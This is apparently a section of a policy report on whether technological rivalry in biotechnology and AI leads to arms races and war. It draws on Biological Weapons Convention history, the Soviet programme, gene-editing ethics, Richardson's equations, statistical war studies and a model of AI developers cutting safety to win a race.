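Earlier arms talks had treated chemical and biological weapons together. Britain proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons, which the Soviet Union opposed until 1971. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in March 1975. It bans states from developing, producing, stockpiling, acquiring, keeping or transferring biological weapons.

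The ban depends on purpose. A state may hold biological materials only of types and in quantities that suit a permitted use, such as making vaccines. *The BWC Working Group* (CBW Events, 2026), a report by the analyst Richard Guthrie, points out that this rule also covers pathogens nobody has discovered yet. But anyone checking compliance has to judge what a laboratory is for, which is difficult because weapons research and civilian research look much alike.

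The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention did not provide for inspectors. A government that suspected another of cheating could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Western governments doubted that inspections would work, and they accepted a weak treaty partly because they thought a country that cheated would gain little. Nuclear negotiators in the same years limited only what they could monitor by satellite, an approach that would not have worked for biological weapons because satellite images could not show what a laboratory was for.

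### Why the Soviet Union cheated

At about the time Nixon ended the American programme, the Soviet government did "essentially the opposite" (Zilinskas 2016, *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*) and began a large expansion of its own programme, based on the new genetic technologies. According to *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, the programme came to include five military facilities and nearly 50 other institutes and factories. Many belonged to Biopreparat, which claimed to be a civilian pharmaceutical organization. Cross and Carus say the programme employed tens of thousands of people. The Soviet Union was also one of the three official custodians of the Biological Weapons Convention, with Britain and the United States.

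Soviet officials apparently believed that the Americans were cheating too. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) reported that this belief may have led to a "massive expansion" of work on anthrax, according to Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, who interviewed former Soviet weapons scientists for their history of the programme. The American government had encouraged the belief in the late 1960s through a secret deception campaign, which falsely implied that it had a hidden biological weapons programme. *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, the Federation of American Scientists' summary of the book, quotes Leitenberg and Zilinskas calling the campaign "a horrendous mistake by the United States".

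The false belief that the Americans were cheating probably made an existing Soviet programme bigger and easier to justify, but it can't be the whole explanation. The programme dated from the 1920s, and people who had broken a treaty had an obvious reason to say they thought the other side had broken it first. Soviet scientists also had their own reasons to support expansion, because Stalin's government had suppressed genetics for years and left Soviet biology far behind. In the early 1970s Yuri Ovchinnikov, a leading molecular biologist, persuaded the country's leaders that the new genetics had military value, and they funded it. The lack of inspectors made expanding the programme less risky.

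Soviet officials feared an American biological weapons programme that had ended, much as American officials had earlier feared a Soviet lead in missiles that did not exist. American officials had used satellites to correct their mistake, but Soviet officials had no equally good way to check on American laboratories, and they knew from their own programme how easily a state could hide weapons work in civilian institutes.

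### How the programme came to light

In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. The United States suspected a breach of the treaty but could not prove it.

Proof of the Soviet programme came from defectors such as Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, who fled to Britain in 1989 and described it. Documents summarized in the National Security Archive's *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (2010) show that Soviet leaders debated how to keep up the cover story while Britain and the United States protested. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme had existed. Cross and Carus recall that a former head of the US National Intelligence Council called the failure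 to judge the programme's size the worst American intelligence failure of the Cold War.

Ken Alibek, then a senior Biopreparat official, visited former American weapons sites in December 1991. Alibek, who defected the next year, later wrote that he had expected to find a biological weapons programme and realized there was none. His account suggests that visits can correct a false belief even when they cannot prove that a whole country is complying. But he was already losing faith in the Soviet system, so other officials might have been harder to convince.

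Britain, Russia and the United States agreed in 1992 to visit one another's biological sites, but the arrangement broke down within a few years, and outsiders never saw inside the main Russian military laboratories. FAS notes that Leitenberg and Zilinskas called the situation "ambiguous and unsatisfactory". In April 2025 the US government went further, saying that Russia and North Korea had offensive biological weapons programmes.

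Rivalry thus helped produce the largest known breach of an arms control treaty, but not an arms race. The United States did not rebuild its biological weapons. This may be partly because for years it did not know the size of the Soviet programme. But even after defectors described the programme, the United States tried to get it shut down rather than start its own.

### Whether new science will start a race

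Cross and Carus expect no biological arms race. They think most states have avoided biological weapons because the weapons have little military use and people find them repugnant, and that recent science has changed neither. They give much more weight to the lack of military use. Governments readily agree to ban weapons they do not want. The number of known programmes peaked at ten in the late 1970s, after the Biological Weapons Convention came into force, and is now historically low even if Iran and China are added to Russia and North Korea.

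They also argue that biological weapons lack the features that made earlier arms races possible. The table sets their argument beside the nuclear case.

| | Nuclear missiles | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Can rivals see a build-up? | Satellites can photograph silos | The work looks like civilian research |
| Can rivals compare forces? | They can count launchers | States rarely keep stockpiles, and there is no agreed measure of strength |
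| Can the owner threaten to use them openly? | Yes, and deterrence depends on it | Only by admitting a breach of the treaty |
| Do they bring prestige? | Often | No, they bring condemnation |

A state can hardly try to match a rival's arsenal without knowing its size. But secrecy can also feed fear, as it did in Moscow. Cross and Carus answer with a recent example. For about a decade Russia has accused the United States of running biological weapons laboratories abroad, including in Ukraine, and there is no evidence that any country has started a weapons programme as a result. When Russia took its accusation to the Security Council in 2022, only China joined it in voting for an investigation. The example is weaker evidence than it looks, because most governments did not believe the Russian claims, whereas Soviet officials were convinced that their fears were justified.

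Political scientist Yelena Biberman and bioethicist Jonathan Moreno take the opposite view in The Hastings Center's *How to Avoid a Genetic Arms Race*. They argue that gene editing and AI protein-design tools are removing the obstacles that made biological weapons impractical, just as rivalry between great powers has returned. They cite a 2012 article in which Vladimir Putin listed genetic science among the bases of future weapons, and a 2020 Chinese military textbook that discusses new biological weapons and attacks on specific ethnic groups. Zilinskas and Mauger (2018) report that Russia's defence minister once told Putin that officials were preparing a plan for weapons based on principles including "genetic" ones. The Russian government later deleted the remark from the public transcript.

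These statements deserve attention, but they are weak evidence of a race. A military textbook may describe a kind of attack because its writers fear it, and a minister's plan may never become a programme. Biberman and Moreno also choose a poor example of past cheating. They mention an alleged Soviet breach in 1981 involving a fungus, a claim many scientists later doubted, but leave out the vast programme that Yeltsin admitted to. That programme would have supported their argument, because Soviet leaders expanded it when a new genetic technology appeared.

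The two sides disagree about whether new science makes biological weapons useful to a state. Biberman and Moreno assume that the obstacles were mainly technical and are now diminishing. Cross and Carus think that even with better laboratory methods, a government has little reason to release a disease it may be unable to control, and that COVID-19 has probably made such a release even less attractive. But if Biberman and Moreno are right about the science, Cross and Carus's own theory would predict more weapons programmes, because under that theory the taboo alone would not restrain states for long.

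The Soviet case gives each side some support. New science helped persuade the Soviet Union to invest heavily in biological weapons, which Cross and Carus treat as an anomaly. But they also note that so little is known about Soviet plans for using the weapons that the armed forces may not have had any for the battlefield. A government can apparently spend enormous sums on a weapon before it knows how it would use it. So technical progress may be dangerous even if it never makes biological weapons useful, as long as ambitious scientists and frightened officials believe it will.

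Counting programmes won't settle the dispute soon. Cross and Carus concede that intelligence agencies can rarely detect a small covert programme, so their historically low count includes only the programmes someone has noticed. Large military programmes are easier to spot because they need special units, training exercises and written doctrine. Those signs in a country with advanced biotechnology would be much better evidence of a race than a laboratory breakthrough. But Cross and Carus consider assassination, sabotage and attacks on farming more likely than open biological warfare, and such uses would leave few of them.

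AI has made the question of capability more pressing. In 2025 Cross and Carus called its effect on the biological threat "untested and unproven". By August 2026 the organizers of a briefing for diplomats said AI was beginning to lower barriers to misuse, according to the conference programme published by the UN disarmament office, UNODA. The briefing included speakers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Shanghai AI Laboratory. If the organizers are right, small groups may become more dangerous, but governments could already hire experts, so AI would not necessarily make them want the weapons more.

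### Commercial and scientific leadership

In its April 2025 report, the US National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology predicted a "ChatGPT moment" for biotechnology and warned that if China got there first, the United States would never catch up. The commission was comparing biotechnology with AI, where the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 suddenly showed the public what language models could do. It inferred that a breakthrough of this kind gives the leader a permanent advantage.

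ChatGPT's history does not support that lesson. OpenAI had a clear lead at first, but Anthropic and Google built models to rival its best within about two years, and DeepSeek was close behind. A new drug would also spread more slowly than a chatbot, because it needs clinical trials, factories and approval from regulators in each country. The comparison works better as a warning that a breakthrough could unexpectedly reveal that China had moved ahead in some part of biotechnology, as DeepSeek's R1 revealed how close Chinese AI was. American firms could probably respond if they still had the scientists and factories.

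The Human Genome Project is a closer precedent because it was a race within biology. An international group of public laboratories, led by the United States, began reading the full human genetic sequence in 1990. In 1998 the American company Celera said it would finish first, and the public project sped up. The two announced draft sequences together in June 2000. China had joined the public project in 1999 and did about 1 percent of the work, which helped train some of its first large sequencing teams. The race produced a faster result but did not give one country lasting control of genetics, and the public laboratories released their data for anyone to use.

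A country that leads in biotechnology could still use its lead to coerce others. China, for example, could withhold drug ingredients in a crisis without breaking the Biological Weapons Convention. Guarding against this requires a second supplier, which arms control cannot provide.

### Limits on altering human beings

In *Promethean Rivalry* (2025), a report for the American security institute CNAS, Bill Drexel compares the AI contest between the United States and China to the nuclear arms race and the space race of the Cold War. He thinks those contests mattered as much for prestige as for military or economic gain, since people around the world judged each superpower by how it handled technologies that changed the human condition. He expects people to judge the United States and China in the same way on what he calls "emerging bioethics", which covers human genetic engineering, embryo selection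 and military biotechnology. AI matters here because it helps scientists understand and alter genes.

Drexel fears a race to the bottom, in which each country relaxes its ethical standards to avoid falling behind. He rates both countries' influence over the rules as high but their chance of cooperating as low, because he thinks their values differ too much. He recommends that the United States extend its lead in AI and draft a political declaration on the responsible use of AI in biotechnology.

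Drexel's space analogy supports a more hopeful conclusion than the one he draws. He calls space a rare area of real cooperation between the United States and the Soviet Union, whose spacecraft docked in orbit in 1975 despite the two countries' deep disagreements. Different values did not prevent that cooperation, so they are not enough to show that cooperation will fail now.

The best-known test of his fear came in November 2018, when the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. He said he wanted to protect them from HIV, which doctors could have done in safer ways. The twins could pass the changes to their own children, and most scientists thought nobody should attempt this yet. More than 100 Chinese scientists condemned him within days. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, and in 2021 China made it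 a crime to implant edited embryos.

The Chinese government punished He Jiankui, and in March 2019 scientists from seven countries called for a moratorium on heritable editing. In a race to the bottom, the government could have celebrated a world first, and other countries could have hurried to match it. The expectation against such editing survived because people treated the violation as a scandal. But it had not prevented the experiment, and several American scientists who knew of He's plans had not raised the alarm in public.

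Pressure to relax the limits now comes partly from American business. In 2025 the entrepreneur Cathy Tie founded a company to work on editing human embryos and at first called it Manhattan Project. Congress has for years barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials that would start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. Commercial demand could weaken that restriction regardless of what China does, although a company might well cite China when asking Congress to lift it.

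### Asilomar and mirror life

Biologists had limited their own work before. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to pause certain experiments with *recombinant DNA*, which joins genetic material from different organisms, until they understood the risks. About 150 people, including Soviet scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments. The US government issued similar rules in 1976 and relaxed them as experience suggested the dangers were smaller than many had feared.

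The pause in recombinant DNA experiments worked under favourable conditions. It lasted only months, and the few laboratories that could do the experiments relied mostly on public money. Little commercial profit was at stake, since the first big biotechnology company, Genentech, did not open until 1976. The organizers also kept biological weapons and the ethics of altering human beings off the agenda. When scientists met at Asilomar, in California, to discuss the safe use of recombinant DNA, the Soviet government was already building Biopreparat to use it for weapons. Asilomar shows that scientists can agree on safety across a political divide, but not that their agreement will bind a government working in secret.

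Mirror life is a newer case. Many of the molecules in living things can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, but natural life uses only one form of each. A mirror organism would use the opposite forms. Nobody has made one, and most specialists think it would take at least a decade. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that immune systems might fail to recognize mirror bacteria, which could then spread widely. They called on researchers not to create mirror organisms unless strong evidence showed that doing so would be safe. Kate Adamala, one of the 38, had been working towards a mirror cell and stopped.

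This restraint came before anyone had a product to defend or a rival to beat. Chinese and Western experts have continued to discuss the subject together. According to UNODA, a Tianjin University scientist and a World Health Organization official spoke at a briefing on mirror biology at the August 2026 meeting on the Biological Weapons Convention. Researchers still disagree about where to stop, because individual mirror molecules could make useful medicines. The agreement will be harder to keep if that work makes it feasible to build a complete mirror organism.

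### The verification talks of 2026

Governments have tried since the 1990s to give the Biological Weapons Convention a way to check compliance. Talks on a binding protocol ended in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft, partly because it thought inspections would expose company and defence secrets without catching cheats. In 2022 the treaty's members set up a working group to try again.

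The working group's members had agreed on about half of their draft report by December 2025, according to CBW Events (2025). By the end of the session of 17–21 August 2026, they had fully or provisionally agreed on 93.5 percent, including nearly all the passages on verification, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). But no passage is final until every member accepts the whole report. The verification passages describe what another working group would discuss after the treaty's review conference in 2027, and do not create inspections.

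Countries have disagreed over the wording of that mandate. In February the United States proposed that verification cover only the articles that ban the weapons and require their destruction. Other countries wanted it to cover more of the treaty, and some wanted to include its promise of peaceful scientific exchange. In August the United States also questioned references to "legally-binding" measures, although other delegations say that no effective system could be voluntary. The dispute over exports is older. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes a split between states that want easier access to biological materials and technology and states that want to keep the right to refuse sales.

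Rivalry affects even minor points in the BWC Working Group. The American delegation wanted to delete a sentence about the Tianjin biosecurity guidelines, which are principles for scientists that Chinese and American universities helped to write. China said that "acknowledge" was the weakest verb it could accept. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) names Iran and Russia as the two countries that had objected to the general direction of the talks. The group works by consensus, so any of these governments can block its report.

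Members have been more willing to share information voluntarily. CBW Events reported that 117 of them had submitted that year's declarations about their laboratories and other relevant activities by December 2025, the sixth record in a row. But that is only about three-fifths of the membership, and nobody routinely checks the declarations. The Soviet Union submitted them in the late 1980s while running its secret programme.

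The working group's last session is scheduled for 7–11 December 2026. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding". Some delegates privately wonder whether a different forum would serve better. Guthrie, in his report for CBW Events, suggests using the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which could cover investigations of alleged attacks. But the protocol bans only the use of biological weapons, so it would not cover secret development and production like the Soviet Union's.

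## Whether technological rivalry leads to arms races and war

People who warn that competition over AI could end in war usually claim that the competition is an arms race and that arms races make war more likely. The first claim is well supported for AI weapons but not for commercial AI or biotechnology. The evidence for the second comes mostly from armies, fleets and military budgets before 1945, and researchers have argued over it for more than forty years.

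### Whether there is an arms race now

In an arms race, rivals react to each other and arm faster. The acceleration is harder to check than the reaction, because armed forces replace old weapons all the time. Governments do sometimes visibly change their plans in response to a rival's actions, so the strategist Colin Gray went too far when he concluded that nobody could define the term usefully. War on the Rocks recounts that he reached this view after writing a widely used definition in 1971.

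In one example involving AI weapons, China used a parade in Beijing in September 2025 to show drones that could fly themselves into battle beside fighter jets. *Mutually automated destruction* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that Pentagon officials decided the American programme was behind and pressed companies to hurry. In March 2026 the California company Anduril began making similar aircraft in Ohio, three months ahead of schedule. The US Air Force had chosen Anduril to develop such an aircraft in April 2024, so the parade slightly accelerated an existing programme.

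Budgets support the same conclusion but are harder to interpret. The Pentagon's Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which develops and buys drones, had $225 million in fiscal year 2026. For 2027 the Pentagon asked for $55 billion, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. The real increase is probably closer to fourfold than 200-fold, because the Pentagon had already requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in 2026, most of it outside the group. China is also one of several reasons for the request. At a Senate hearing in May, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, spoke of China but also of lessons from the war with Iran, such as the need to find mines in the Strait of Hormuz.

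Military spending does not automatically produce usable weapons. *The Business of Military AI* (Ayoub, 2026) puts Pentagon spending on new technologies in the tens of billions of dollars. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) uses autonomous drones to identify eight bottlenecks that slow the armed forces in adopting AI. Chinese spending is even harder to judge. A Washington consultancy estimates that China now spends more each year on military equipment than the United States does (CBS News, *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says*). But that total covers all military equipment, so it does not show how much China spends on AI.

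The technology writer Charles Ferguson (2026), in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, thinks the contest as a whole is an arms race. He argues that no human staff could direct hundreds of thousands of weapons a day, so military power will depend on AI and on the capacity to make drones. Ukraine expects to build ten million drones in 2026 and Chinese manufacturers between 8 and 15 million, while the Pentagon plans for 300,000 by 2027. The Chinese figure appears to include civilian drones, so it better indicates what China could produce in a war than what its army has. Ferguson's clearest case is Russia and Ukraine, where drone makers change their designs within weeks. But they are reacting to each other during a war that had already begun, so their race cannot have caused it.

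Most scholars do not call the competition over AI as a whole an arms race. According to Hatz, their main reason is that AI is a general-purpose technology, not a particular weapon. They prefer "technology race", but accept that it could include an arms race in military AI. James Lewis of CEPA, a Washington research institute, similarly calls AI a software tool that dozens of private companies develop for profit. He adds that people could count battleships and missiles to see who was ahead, whereas the best measures of success in AI are revenue and market share.

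The claim that AI is not a weapon is the weaker part of this argument, because railways were not weapons either and Prussia still used them to build up military power. The motive for developing AI matters more. Niall Ferguson cites forecasts that the big American technology companies will spend an average of at least $800 billion a year on equipment and buildings, which is about 15 times what the Pentagon wants for its drone group. The companies expect most of their income to come from ordinary customers. Competition over frontier AI is therefore a technology race that includes an arms race. It would become more of an arms race if governments began to pay for the largest training runs or direct them for military ends.

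Biotechnology fits the definition of an arms race least, because few countries are known to have biological weapons programmes and the American biotechnology commission requested money mainly for research and industry.

### Richardson's model

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist and Quaker who served in an ambulance unit in the First World War, wrote the best-known mathematical account of arms races. It appeared in full in *Arms and Insecurity* (1960), seven years after his death. He described two rivals with a pair of equations:

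d*x*/d*t* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*

d*y*/d*t* = *lx* − *by* + *h*

Here *x* and *y* are the two countries' levels of armament, which Richardson measured by military spending, and the left-hand sides are how fast those levels change. The term *ky* is the first country's reaction to its rival's arms, and *k* is the strength of that reaction. The term *ax*, which Richardson called fatigue, is the drag from the cost of the country's own arms. Grievance, *g*, covers everything that would make the country arm even against an unarmed rival, such as a claim to territory, and is negative if goodwill prevails. The letters *l*, *b* and *h* are the second country's equivalents of *k*, *a* and *g*.

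If fatigue outweighs reaction, so that *ab* is greater than *kl*, both countries stop building at some point. The first settles at

*x* = (*bg* + *kh*)/(*ab* − *kl*)

If *a* and *b* are 0.3, *k* and *l* are 0.2, and *g* and *h* are 1, the numerator is 0.5 and the denominator is 0.05, so the first country settles at 10, and by symmetry so does the second. If *k* and *l* rise to 0.4, each country reacts to its rival more strongly than cost holds it back, and the build-up has no limit. The table shows each country's build-up from zero.

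| Year | Arms if reaction is 0.2 | Arms if reaction is 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 3.9 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 6.3 | 17.2 |
| 20 | 8.6 | 63.9 |

After two years the stable and unstable paths are still close, and an observer with rough figures could not tell them apart. Richardson advised looking at an arms race's acceleration as well as its speed. Yearly increases shrink on the stable path, as they did in the Anglo-German naval race by 1913, and grow on the unstable one. An observer cannot tell from one big American budget request for drones which path military AI is on.

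Strong reactions do not always lead to a runaway race. If *k* and *l* stay at 0.4 but *g* and *h* are −1, so that each country starts with some goodwill, the balance is still at 10 but is now a tipping point. Two countries that start at 9 disarm, and two that start at 11 arm without limit. Richardson thought Europe had been near such a balance in 1907 and 1908, and that slightly less arming then might have prevented the First World War. Few historians would accept this explanation, since it leaves out nearly everything that happened in July 1914.

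He also treated trade as offsetting threats, which is relevant to the United States and China because they trade so much with each other. He estimated that to cancel out the arms race of the 1930s, trade would have had to grow two and a half times as fast as it had shrunk between 1929 and 1933.

Richardson's equations assume that governments react automatically, but real governments can stop, negotiate or attack. They also react to what they believe about a rival, and in the case of the missile gap that belief was wrong. The equations represent arms as a single number, so they cannot account for a new weapon making old ones obsolete. Reactions also take time. *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries* (2026) adds a delay and finds that when the delay exceeds a critical length, a race that would have settled can instead rise and fall in cycles.

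The most serious omission from Richardson's equations is war. Professor Piaggio remarked that endless growth in arms suggested bankruptcy rather than war. Richardson answered that the strain of mutual threats could become so great that war came as a relief, but his equations don't show when this would happen. By his own count, historians had mentioned an arms race in only 10 of the 84 wars between 1820 and 1929. He thought they might have missed some because they seldom looked at the statistics.

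### Counting arms races and wars

*Arms Races and Escalation* (Wallace, 1979) began the modern statistical debate over whether arms races lead to war. Michael Wallace calculated how fast each side had been arming before 99 serious disputes involving major powers. He reported that 23 of the 28 disputes that followed an arms race became wars, compared with 3 of the other 71. The article came out during the American debate over the second SALT treaty and drew attention well beyond universities.

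Paul Diehl could not reproduce Wallace's result. Wallace had scored each dispute by multiplying the two sides' rates of growth in military spending. If both countries raise spending by 10 percent, the score is 100, but it is also 100 if one raises it by 50 percent and the other by 2 percent, which is a largely one-sided buildup. Wallace also counted each pair of enemies as a separate war. A war between two powers on one side and three on the other would count six times, so the two world wars supplied most of his cases. He included the Soviet Union and Japan in 1945, when the Second World War was almost over.

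Diehl (1983), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, repeated the test on major-power disputes from 1816 to 1970. He counted an arms race only if both sides had raised military spending by an average of at least 8 percent a year for three years, and he combined the pairs that belonged to the same war. With these changes, most of the difference disappeared. Sample (1997), in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, tried various combinations of the two men's measures and lists of disputes, and found a link in every one. The table includes her result from applying Diehl's measure to a longer list of disputes.

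| Study | Wars after an arms race | Wars without one |
|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) |
| Sample | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |

If arms races made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap like Diehl's about 30 percent of the time, but one like Sample's only about three times in 10,000. Diehl therefore showed that Wallace had exaggerated, but 13 races are too few to rule out a real effect. Sample's figures are the best of the three and much less alarming than Wallace's. In her data, nearly three-quarters of the disputes that followed an arms race did not become wars, and more than half of the wars had no arms race before them.

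Sample also found that many arms races that seemed to end peacefully were followed within five years by war between the same countries. This suggests that counting only immediate wars misses some of the danger. But something other than the arms race could start a war in that time, so wars within five years also have to be counted for disputes without an arms race.

All three studies also start from disputes, so they miss any arms race that frightened both sides into avoiding confrontation. *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles* (Gibler, Rider and Hutchison, 2005) included such cases by identifying arms races between rivals from 1816 to 1993 whether or not a dispute followed. It found that arms races made both disputes and wars more likely, which is strong evidence against the idea that they usually deter conflict.

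More recent records of confrontations between rivals show a similar gap. Of the 95 confrontations that followed a build-up on both sides, 20 (21 percent) killed at least 1,000 people, compared with 8 percent of the other 2,229. The list of build-ups is still provisional, but the results agree with Sample's figures, which suggests that disputes after an arms race have become wars about three times as often as other disputes.

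### Whether rivalry causes both

A link of this size does not prove that arms races cause wars. Countries arm against enemies they already expect to fight, so hostility could cause both. In *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, Crescenzi and Diehl (1998) responded to Sample by calling for tests of whether the connection was direct, indirect or spurious.

An invented example shows how misleading the raw figures could be. Suppose there are 1,000 disputes, 200 between bitter rivals and 800 between milder ones. Bitter disputes become wars 30 percent of the time and mild ones 5 percent, whether or not an arms race came first. An arms race precedes 100 of the bitter disputes but only 40 of the mild ones.

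| | Disputes | Wars | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| After an arms race | 100 bitter, 40 mild | 30 + 2 | 23% |
| Without one | 100 bitter, 760 mild | 30 + 38 | 8% |

The result looks very like Sample's, although in this example arms races cause no wars at all.

Researchers have tried to separate the effect of military build-ups from that of rivalry by comparing disputes that are otherwise alike. In *Military Buildups, War, and Realpolitik* (1998), Sample controlled for the issue at stake, earlier disputes between the two countries, the balance of power and the burden of military spending, and still found a strong link between build-ups and escalation. In *Just Part of the Game?* (2011), Toby Rider, Michael Findley and Diehl studied the years from 1816 to 2000 and concluded that rivalry accounts for much of the apparent effect. Sample replied in 2012, using three lists of rivals, and found that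 build-ups made escalation more likely both between rivals and between other countries.

Territorial disputes are a likely common cause of arms races and wars. *Uncertainty, salient stakes, and the causes of conventional arms races* (2013) finds that arms races are most likely between rivals who dispute territory, and soon after a new leader takes office. Territorial disputes are also the most likely to lead to war. Two countries that arm and then fight over land might therefore have fought even without the arms race.

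Arms races appear to be a warning sign of war and probably add to the danger, but nobody has measured by how much. The main source of danger between the United States and China is Taiwan, and both would be arming over it even if neither had developed AI. An agreement to limit AI weapons might make a crisis over Taiwan easier to manage, but it would not resolve the dispute.

### Arms races after 1945

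Sample (2002), in *The Outcomes of Military Buildups*, found that build-ups on both sides made war more likely in disputes between two major states or two minor states, but not between a major and a minor state. However, among major states after the Second World War, the cases most relevant to this report, there was no pattern of escalation.

Major states have fought each other so rarely since 1945 that Sample had few wars in which to look for a pattern. The main exception is the American war with China in Korea, which began before China had nuclear weapons. The figures are consistent with the obvious explanation, that nuclear weapons made arms races safe, but also with the superpowers having been lucky.

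Newer evidence on military spending is mildly reassuring. *Military Spending and War* (Benmelech and Monteiro, 2025), a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, covers 161 countries over 75 years. It found no rise in conflict in the first few years after a country increased its military spending. A 12 percent increase was associated with a 2 percent fall in the chance of conflict ten years later, or about half a percentage point off the usual 26 percent chance in any year.

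Most of those conflicts were civil wars, and spending had no clear effect on wars between states. When Benmelech and Monteiro looked at pairs of countries, higher joint spending had no clear effect on direct fighting between the two. It reduced conflict only when they included indirect cases, such as one country backing the other's enemies. Higher spending was followed by a lower risk of conflict in democracies and a slightly higher risk in autocracies. They measured spending rather than arms races, so a country that armed while its rival did nothing counts the same as one in a race. Their paper is good evidence that larger budgets do not usually start wars quickly, but much weaker evidence about what happens when two great powers arm against each other.

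Trager (2024), in *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict*, finds that an unstable nuclear balance, in which one side would gain by striking first, makes conventional war much less likely. Leaders who fear that any fighting could quickly turn nuclear have more reason to avoid it. This complicates Westad's worry about AI and speed, because a system that helped find an enemy's missiles might make both governments more careful before a war as well as hastier during one.

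Greater caution would not necessarily make the world safer. Suppose instability cuts the chance of a conventional war from 4 percent to 1 percent, but raises the chance that such a war turns nuclear from 5 percent to 50 percent. The chance of nuclear war would then rise from 0.2 percent to 0.5 percent.

### Whether more great powers mean more wars

Westad's comparison with 1914 also assumes that several great powers are more dangerous than two. Political scientists disagreed about this on theoretical grounds in the 1960s. Kenneth Waltz argued that two powers watch each other closely and make fewer mistakes. Karl Deutsch and J. David Singer argued in *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability* (1964) that when there are more powers, each has less attention for any one rival, so quarrels are less likely to build up.

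Simple arithmetic favours Waltz at first. With *n* powers there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs that could fight, so two powers form one pair and five form ten. If the single pair has a 10 percent chance of war in a decade, five powers are equally safe only if each of their pairs has a chance of about 1 percent. Deutsch and Singer argued that the risk for each pair would fall as the number of powers rose, but their theory does not show that it would fall that far.

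The historical studies do not agree either. Singer, Stuart Bremer and John Stuckey (1972) studied the major states from 1820 to 1965 and found that greater concentration of power went with more war in the nineteenth century and less in the twentieth. Jack Levy (1985), who went back to 1495, found wars between great powers more frequent in bipolar periods but more destructive in multipolar ones. Ted Hopf (1991) found that Europe's shift to bipolarity in the early sixteenth century, when the Hapsburgs and the Ottomans came to dominate it, made little difference. He thought it mattered more whether military technology favoured attack or defence.

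There have been very few bipolar systems, and the only recent one was also the first with nuclear weapons, so nobody can tell whether bipolarity or nuclear weapons kept the peace after 1945. The number of powers is therefore a poor basis for predicting war today. Hopf's finding is more useful for AI, because governments can study whether a particular AI system helps the attacker and can choose which systems to build.

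### When a close race becomes dangerous

A technology race can also do harm without a war, if the competitors neglect safety. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In their model, several teams compete to build a powerful AI first. Each team chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its AI will be safe if it wins. Safety slows a team, so its progress is its capability minus *s*. If the winner's AI is unsafe, everyone suffers a disaster.

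In the simplest version no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. Each then chooses

*s* = *μ*/(*ne*)

up to a maximum of 1. Here *n* is the number of teams, and *μ* is how far apart their capabilities could be. Enmity, *e*, measures how much each team minds losing, from 0 if it does not care who wins to 1 if a rival's victory would be as bad as a disaster.

| Teams | Possible gap in capability (*μ*) | Enmity (*e*) | Chance of disaster |
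|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 75% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% |

The danger is greatest when the teams are closely matched, because a small cut in safety can then decide who wins. It also grows with the number of teams and their enmity. If the two teams in the second row halve their enmity, the danger disappears, even though they are as closely matched as before.

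Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that the danger rises as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. The teams in their model cannot make agreements or see how careful their rivals are being, so the finding may not count against every kind of openness between the United States and China. Inspectors who checked safety could make a bargain possible, though checking only how advanced each country's AI was might make matters worse.

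According to Hatz, Stafford and colleagues' model also points to particular dangers when competitors are closely matched. Whether China and the United States are close in this sense depends on how much time a developer could save by being careless. If skipping tests saved three months, a company seven months ahead could run them and keep its lead, but a company two months ahead might not think it could. Leading American companies are often closer to one another than to their Chinese rivals, so some of the pressure to skip tests would exist without China. Neither model includes a decision to attack, so they provide evidence about accidents but not about war.

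### What evidence would settle the question

Researchers would need several years of spending figures, with dates, for particular weapons in both countries to show that military AI has become a sustained arms race. They could then check whether increases on one side regularly follow increases on the other, and whether the yearly increases are growing, as in Richardson's unstable case. The Indian Express reports that the budgets are classified and intelligence officers watch factories and parades to guess what their rivals are doing.

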